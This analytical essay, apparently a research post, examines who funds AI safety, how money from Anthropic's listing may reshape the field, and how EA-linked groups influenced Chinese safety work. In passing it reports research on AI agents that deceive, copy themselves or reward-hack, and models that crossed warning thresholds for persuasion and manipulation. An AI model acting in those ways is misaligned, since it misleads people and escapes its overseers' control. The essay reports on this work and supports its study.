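According to one analysis, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Over the whole period in the dataset, philanthropists still gave more, at $415 million compared with $339 million from governments.

The largest government entries match official figures, but some include private money or combine several years of funding. The dataset credits the UK AI Security Institute with $159 million. About $125 million of this is the £100 million that the British government announced in 2023 for the institute's predecessor. The rest corresponds to the £27 million available to the Alignment Project, the institute's grant programme for alignment research, and some of that came from OpenAI, Microsoft and other partners. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million. Canada promised 50 million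 Canadian dollars over five years, and the dataset enters all of it at once.

The dataset understates philanthropic funding. It contains only $177 million in itemised grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) over the funder's whole history. A funder digest on the EA Forum estimated that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 alone, which is more than all the government money in the dataset. Governments have clearly become important funders, but they have almost certainly not overtaken philanthropy.

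The person who collected the data acknowledges most of these weaknesses. They worked alone, searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, and looked for government programmes in particular. The grants also exclude what companies spend on their own research. Interpretability received only about $1 million in itemised grants, although researchers published some 657 papers on it in 2025, presumably because Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for much of this work themselves. A separate list of venture capital shows $268 million for five safety and security start-ups but omits the $80 million that Irregular raised in 2025.

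Annual spending is a better comparison. The British institute's budget is about £50 million ($63 million) a year, according to the dataset. ARIA would add $18 million a year if it spends its money over four years. Canada adds $7 million, and Australia, which has promised 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years, adds $5 million. These four come to about $93 million a year. Based on the funder digest's figures, donors other than Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for another $55 million, although some of them may have EA ties too. The total is $148 million, compared with $495 million from the three EA-linked funders.

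### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute began in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, when Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on the models behind such chatbots. The taskforce's initial funding of £100 million was more than twice McAleese's estimate of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety that year. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and in May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

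People with EA ties supplied some of the expertise, though EA did not supply the money. Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board with Yoshua Bengio and national security officials. The Center for AI Safety and the team that became METR were early partners. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had helped start GovAI at Oxford and then worked at OpenAI. Other senior people had different backgrounds. The chairman, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had written a newspaper essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Christopher Summerfield is an Oxford neuroscientist.

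Without EA, Britain would very likely still have spent money on AI safety in 2023, because ChatGPT had made AI a political issue and Sunak saw an opportunity. But it would have had more trouble finding people who had already tested models for dangerous autonomy. A taskforce of security officials and ordinary computer scientists might have worked on cyberattacks and weapons first and loss of control later.

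The institute also makes grants. One programme, worth up to £8.5 million, supports research on protecting society from AI's effects, such as deepfakes and failures in critical services. The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per project and announced its first 60 grants in early 2026. It pays mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to work on alignment and control. According to the timing view, only EA-linked donors would fund these subjects, which was true in 2021, when Redwood was new, but is no longer true.

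### Other newcomers

ARIA, a British state agency that funds research too risky for ordinary grant committees, gives its programme directors a lot of freedom. David Dalrymple used that freedom to design Safeguarded AI, its programme on mathematical safety guarantees. He had previously been a research fellow at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so the state is funding an idea developed by someone from an EA-linked institute. Yoshua Bengio later joined the programme as scientific director.

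Canada is the best example of a government acting without visible help from EA. It launched its AI safety institute in November 2024. Unlike most countries, it could draw on famous scientists of its own. A large part of the research money goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that had backed Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks since 2004, and Yoshua Bengio had co-chaired the government's advisory council on AI.

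The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn. Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of it, so the programme is EA-linked in the narrow sense, although the foundation is a government agency with its own reviewers.

The OpenAI Foundation could become much larger than any of these. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, consistent with the company's late-2025 valuation of $500 billion. The foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which includes safety but is much broader. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the resilience work. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the work on diseases, came from Coefficient Giving.

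| Funder | Known amount | What it supports | EA-linked role |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at the start, then about £50 million a year | Model testing, research on alignment and control | Some senior staff, advisers and early partners |
| ARIA (UK) | £59 million | AI with mathematical safety guarantees | Designer came from Bostrom's institute |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Academic and government research | None known in its design |
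| US National Science Foundation | $20 million | Academic research on safe learning systems | Open Philanthropy paid $5 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million (2025) | The science of testing and understanding AI | Center for AI Safety offered grantees computing power |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum | $9.2 million in two rounds (2024 and 2025) | Tests for biological, cyber and agent risks | Jaan Tallinn gave alongside AI companies and other donors |
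| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion promised, share for safety unknown | Health and AI resilience | A former Coefficient manager leads the health work |

Most of this money came from taxpayers, companies and donors with no EA ties, but EA-linked people often helped decide how to spend it. Those people now have other employers, and the programmes could continue without Coefficient. This is much less useful for judging what would have happened if EA had never existed. For example, a British minister could take advice from Christiano in 2023 only because Christiano had already spent years working on AI safety.

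Government priorities can also change. The American AI Safety Institute, where Christiano became head of AI safety in 2024, dropped "safety" from its name the next year and shifted its focus towards standards and innovation. The British institute has fared better under governments of two parties, but these changes show that if the field relied on governments instead of donors, it would be subject to governments' priorities.

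### The money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, a stake worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to the Associated Press. That is about 280 times Coefficient's estimated AI safety giving in 2025, so even a tiny share of it, if given to AI safety, would greatly increase the field's funding.

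Anthropic's founders have so far turned very little of it into cash. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* reported that each planned to sell about 3.3 million shares in the listing, worth roughly $275 million at the final price. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

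Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published a month before the listing, separately commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, this stake is worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline, which the company had not disclosed when it announced the fund. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, growth to $2.25 trillion would let the board raise the stake to 7 per cent, or about $158 billion.

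Not all of the fund should be counted as money for AI safety. Anthropic says its safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company because that research also has commercial value. It suggests that the fund could make large gifts to traditional non-profits, pay particular groups of people and help workers displaced by AI. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which has not yet said who will run it.

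Employees may matter more to safety non-profits than the fund does. Anthropic matches their gifts of equity with extra shares, and the match could be as high as three to one for some early hires. About half the staff use donation matching, according to Olson. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund, the founders' pledge and the matching programme together cover roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares. The fund accounts for 5 per cent and the founders for about 7.5 per cent. If all these percentages refer to the same total, employees' gifts and the company's match make up the remaining 7.5 per cent or so.

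Most of the shares will become available gradually:

- In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth of shares, Transformer reports.
- Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.
- After that, most must commit to a price, date and number of shares in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale.
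- The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* took this from a version of the prospectus that preceded the final price.

The last date should come by about mid-May 2027. Many employees cannot give away most of their shares before the spring either, so a safety non-profit that needs money this winter still depends mainly on its existing donors.

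A shortage of grantmakers may slow funding further. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. He expects them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon, or between $17 million and $33 million each. Hazell works at Coefficient, which wants to recruit more grantmakers, but his estimate is plausible for such a small profession.

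### Is this effective-altruist money?

Anthropic's wealth comes from customers and from investors who mostly want a profit, but it also owes a lot to EA, since Tallinn and FTX led the company's first two large funding rounds. I think the best test of whether the donations will be EA money is who chooses the recipients, because the origins of the wealth don't settle the question.

By that test, an engineer who asks Longview where to give adds to EA-linked funding even if she has never called herself an effective altruist. At least one Anthropic co-founder plans to give to children's savings through the Trump Accounts scheme, which would not count. The company's own gifts are harder to classify. Anthropic (2026) says it has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This is safety funding from a company with EA roots, but it also supports regulation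 that Anthropic favours for its own reasons.

I suspect much of the employees' giving to AI safety will count as EA-linked, because new donors will need advice and most experienced advisers and grantmakers in the area work for EA-linked organisations. If so, the field's dependence on EA could grow even as the number of donors rises. Coefficient's share of funding would fall, but the people who choose the grants would still know one another.

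### Paying the people who judge Anthropic

An evaluator that depends on gifts from Anthropic's staff has a reason to judge Anthropic leniently, since a damning report could reduce the value of its donors' shares. The forum post *ea as a moloch nobody chose* argues that this could distort the field without anyone intending it. Anthropic employees share friends, advisers, information and a financial interest in the company. Their gifts might therefore go mainly to work compatible with Anthropic's success, and groups that want the company to stop building frontier models might get very little.

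The post addresses the objection that Anthropic's staff disagree with one another and that people in drug companies sometimes fund critics of the industry. It replies that the effect can occur without unanimity if enough people agree, and that future grants will show whether the post is right. It also acknowledges that growing government funding works against the effect. I find the argument convincing as a warning, but it can't be tested yet because most of the money hasn't been given out.

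A cruder version of this argument spread in September 2026, when a post by the writer Kevin Bass drew nearly 5 million views. Bass claimed that METR ultimately relies on Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. The claim is partly true. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025, and Forbes later estimated it at up to 0.8 per cent of the company, which would be about $12 billion at the listing price. But Coefficient's chief executive says the shares did not go to Coefficient, and METR's published list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. The criticism would apply better to Redwood, FAR.AI or Epoch, because they depend on Coefficient, whose main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, have a non-profit that gains when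 Anthropic's value rises.

METR avoids much of this problem by refusing donations from staff at frontier AI companies, but this means giving up what may become the largest source of money in its field. It can evidently afford to do so for now, since it announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, about four times its Audacious grant.

The rule, as METR states it, covers employees but not investors, and METR still benefits from recommendations by Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn has a large stake in Anthropic, but he is unlikely to punish METR for a harsh report, because he has long feared what such companies are building. Still, METR could answer its critics better if it published how much money it gets from people with large stakes in the companies it assesses.

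Full public funding would remove this conflict. The British institute can test Anthropic's models without asking Anthropic's shareholders for money, but its Alignment Project has taken contributions from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those contributions pay for outside research rather than tests of either company's models, which is a sensible limit.

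## What followed when EA-linked organisations worked with Chinese researchers

If Chinese laboratories do little frontier safety work because China lacks effective altruists, EA-linked organisations that work with Chinese researchers should make some difference. A few have tried since the early 2020s. They helped bring senior Chinese scientists into an international debate, and one organisation with looser EA ties wrote a risk framework with a state-backed laboratory. But no Chinese company is known to have tested its models or changed a policy because of these organisations.

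### Who they are and who pays them

Concordia AI has done the most inside China. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference biography of its founder, calls it a "social enterprise" in Beijing and says Tse is a former investment banker. GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists him as an affiliate of that think tank, which Open Philanthropy has funded, and credits him with the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng was a research fellow at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. She also helped write the international report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio leads, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names her again. Concordia has no publicly known grant from an EA-linked funder, so it falls outside even the broad definition if judged by funding alone, and its documented ties to EA are personal.

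The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, have closer ties. FAR.AI, which gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, developed the first dialogue with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk. Heide and McGurk then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum was a FAR.AI project until it began to separate in late 2024, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* announced its independence in May 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants worth $1,167,513. Its *FAR AI* records another $1.8 million in April 2024 for FAR.AI's events and outreach, but not whether any of it paid for the dialogues. By 2025 the dialogues had also attracted a conventional donor, the Packard Foundation, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*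 lists $450,000 for them over two years.

The Future of Life Institute is EA-linked in the broad sense through its co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its main documented contribution in China is a 2024 panel appearance in Beijing by Max Tegmark, another co-founder.

EA's involvement in this work has been very small. The two grants to the Safe AI Forum come to about 0.3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, by the funder digest's estimate. No EA-linked donor is known to have bought a board seat at a Chinese laboratory or led the first funding round of a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic. Disappointing results would therefore be weak evidence that a large EA community in China would achieve nothing.

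The table lists the main results, starting with those furthest from what companies do.

| Result | Date | Part played by EA-linked organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by scientists | 2023–2025 | Caused the texts, but probably not the concern behind them |
| Translated books and lectures | 2021–2022 | Helped |
| Technical papers | 2022–2026 | Mostly recorded them |
| China's institute network | 2025 | Helped with the idea and the focus |
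| Company commitments | 2024–2025 | Helped indirectly, through Western examples |
| Shanghai risk framework | 2025 | Concordia co-wrote it |
| Tests and policies inside companies | 2025–2026 | Recorded them |

### Statements and books

The first dialogue took place in Oxford in October 2023. Several of China's most prominent AI scientists signed its statement, which called for coordinated global action to stop uncontrolled frontier AI from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. Some Chinese scientists had signed the statement on extinction in May 2023. Dialogues followed in Beijing and Venice, and another produced a "Shanghai Consensus" in July 2025.

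These texts would not exist without the organisers, but Chinese concern about AI safety is older. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, dates it to the late 2010s, among a few Chinese technical experts. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. In 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

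Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, is one of the main conveners of the dialogues, so he does more than receive Western ideas. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

It is harder to tell whether the dialogues influenced policy. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' account of the Venice meeting, former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang says many governments, including China's, have used the statements in forming policy. Zhang supports the dialogues and does not name a specific rule. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, also says that unofficial dialogues like these informed later official negotiations. Even if they did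 influence diplomats, they may not have affected work in laboratories.

EA-linked books may have influenced Chinese researchers more than meetings did. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists who advised the government on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence. It summarised possible approaches to alignment based on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and also cited Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. So EA-linked writing had reached senior Chinese scientists two years before the first dialogue, and they did not need a local EA community to read it.

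That same year Huang and the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a leading state-backed laboratory, endorsed the Chinese translation of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Russell's reputation means a Chinese publisher would probably have wanted the book anyway. Concordia itself ran a lecture series on alignment, which it called the first in China, and translated alignment papers to promote it. The speakers included Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Tegmark. Nobody seems to have checked what the audience did afterwards.

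### Papers and outside tests

Chinese researchers now publish on most of the subjects that Western safety researchers care about. One Chinese benchmark, SALAD-Bench, tests among other things whether a model will help with weapons, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported Chinese work on AI agents that copy themselves by late 2025, and *AI Safety in China #25* reported new papers on deception by agents in early 2026. On the timing view, work on deception and loss of control will come last in China. That may still be true of companies, but Chinese academics already study both.

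Concordia mostly counted and described these papers. It has an interest in showing a Western audience that the field is healthy. In *Op-Ed*, a piece for TIME, Tse attacks the argument that America can neglect AI safety because China does. Concordia's interest doesn't make its counts wrong, but few other organisations collect such figures.

Concordia has since begun doing some testing itself. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, and its first report was for the third quarter of 2025. In May 2026 Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. Those trends cover developers worldwide, so they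 don't show how Chinese companies are doing. Concordia tests models from outside the companies that develop them, and those companies are free to ignore the results.

### How China got its institute network

In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing bodies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory among the founding members.

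Singer and colleagues describe how it came about. Chinese scientists who were already worried about AI began taking part in international forums in 2023. Britain invited China to its summit at Bletchley Park that November, despite protests, and the Chinese delegation signed a declaration on catastrophic risks. The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes at the same event, which gave Chinese experts something to copy. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded to Tegmark's comments by saying they liked the idea of a Chinese institute.

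Later developments came from within China. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership included an AI safety supervision system among its goals for the next five years. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become the national institute, and some put up websites claiming to represent it. The network made it unnecessary to choose between them. Fu, Yao and Xue had the government contacts to get it approved, which no foreign non-profit could have supplied.

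EA-linked people organised the extinction statement and the Oxford dialogue, and some advised the British taskforce before Bletchley. But Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the network mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. It would have had that motive no matter who started those discussions.

EA may have had more effect on the subject matter. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese network focused on catastrophe, and its launch document calls for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Western non-profits can work more easily in France and India than in China, so openness to EA does not explain the difference. The convictions of Yao and a few others explain it better, though some of those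 people had spent years in discussions that EA-linked groups helped to organise.

The network had achieved little at home by mid-2025. It seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and it did not test models, although some of its members did. Singer and colleagues suggested that the World AI Conference in July would be an early test of its influence. The network held the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, and the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people might use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the conference also issued an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but that it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

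This history calls for some caution because its authors are fairly close to EA. Guest works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which has EA roots. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* records a grant of $443,732 in April 2025 for research led by Matt Sheehan, who commented on a draft of the paper. The grant may have had nothing to do with the paper. Bias from these ties would presumably exaggerate the role of the international safety community, but the paper gives much of the credit to Chinese officials and scientists.

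### Company commitments and the Shanghai framework

Three Chinese companies have signed the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

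EA-linked groups had some part in the Western frameworks that came before the Seoul commitments, so they influenced the Chinese version indirectly. They did not run the Chinese alliance, and the ministry's guidance is a more obvious reason for a company to sign.

Singer has described "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes this with caution. It argues that the Party's political goals for AI constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety would count as unsafe in a freer society. A company might therefore keep its safety promises mainly by controlling what its chatbot says about politics.

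The risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published in July 2025 is the best evidence of EA-linked influence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Tse, names the two as co-authors. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits. A developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict release once a model crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or deployment once it crosses a red line. In an accompanying technical report, researchers tested recent models and found none past a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.

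METR's and Anthropic's policies use the same basic idea. Concordia knew those policies well, and the framework would probably look different without its involvement. But the laboratory had the researchers to run the tests, and its own reasons to care. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the laboratory's director also chairs the safety working group of a national standards body. Concordia clearly helped, but it would go too far to say that it caused the laboratory's interest.

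Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute, and its framework does not bind any company. Almost a year after the framework came out, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had not published their own, even though they had this template from a respected Chinese institution. Ignorance of Western safety ideas is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of published frameworks. A defender of the EA explanation could plausibly reply that templates are useless without people inside the company who care about them, but nobody has tried placing such people at these companies.

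### What changed inside Chinese companies

In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, but the details available don't show a concern about catastrophe. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a data team set up in 2023, its head used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, and its work includes collecting, cleaning and generating training data.

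*AI Safety in China*, the Concordia newsletter, reported three more relevant developments that autumn. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, Kimi's developer limited the model's use for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek had ways to reduce reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits flaws in how it is scored. A company might take any of these steps for commercial reasons. For example, an agent that cheats on its tasks is a bad product in any country. There is no sign that Concordia brought about these changes.

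The law is a more visible cause of change. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued rules requiring companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees that review projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Stock market rules have also helped outsiders, because Z.ai and MiniMax had to describe their businesses to investors before listing their shares, and the documents they wrote to do so discuss safety.

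The Chinese state has also expanded external testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In February 2026 CAICT added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. CAICT does roughly the same work as METR and Apollo in the West, but it does not need philanthropic funding to do it.

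CAICT's priorities differ from METR's, however. Working with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT tested DeepSeek's R1, found sensitive categories in 6 per cent of the model's reasoning processes and called this a new kind of "content security risk". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that late in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. The state can evidently replace EA as a source of money and tests, but it decides for itself what to study.

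### How people in China received effective altruism

The 2023 forum post *AI Safety in China* called EA "a toxic brand" in China and advised the field to cut its ties with the movement. Its author guessed that fewer than ten people in the country were doing technical work on alignment. Most people in the field were expatriates, and nearly all of them were trying to recruit others, with little success. Chinese researchers also found some EA groups' hiring policy repugnant, because it required people to promise never to work on making AI more capable.

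The post claimed that AI safety seemed less weird to people in China than to people in the West, and that Chinese officials would listen to Chinese experts. Another participant in the debate, who worked in the Chinese technology industry, had raised AI risk with colleagues. The colleagues typically found it interesting, said they might change jobs if a company paid well for such work, and went back to what they were doing. That writer thought bringing EA, rationalism and AI safety to China as a package was unnecessary and would do harm.

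Others disagreed. One commenter, who had not lived in China since 2015, replied that many young Chinese people shared altruistic values. The commenter's recent interview about AI safety in a well-known Chinese magazine had got more than 100,000 views on WeChat, and a few readers had written to express interest in EA or AI safety. Both accounts are anecdotal, and both may be accurate, since a magazine's readers differ from a technology company's engineers.

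The pessimists were wrong about the future of the field. One of them complained in a 2023 post that Chinese effective altruists had spent more than five years on field-building without producing a field, and predicted the same result after another five. But in May 2024 Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers on frontier safety a month over the previous half-year, and identified 11 groups that had written a substantial share of them. By the middle of 2026 the monthly figure was three or four times higher. These counts are not comparable with the 2023 estimates, which were guesses at how many people had jobs in AI safety, because many of the researchers who wrote these papers would not have said they worked in that field. Even so, 11 active groups are hard to reconcile with an estimate of fewer than ten people, unless the field grew extremely fast or the estimate left out researchers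 at universities.

The growth came mostly through Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories, without an EA label. Critics of EA in China had recommended something close to this, although they expected high salaries to attract people, and there is little evidence of such salaries. The shortage of self-described effective altruists did not stop Chinese scientists from taking up the subject.

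Western donors could not easily have expanded this work. A forum commenter later argued that if Open Philanthropy started sending millions of dollars to Chinese safety groups, the Chinese government would see it as a foreign influence operation and might crack down on the whole field. If that is right, a Chinese counterpart to Redwood or METR would have had to raise most of its money in China.
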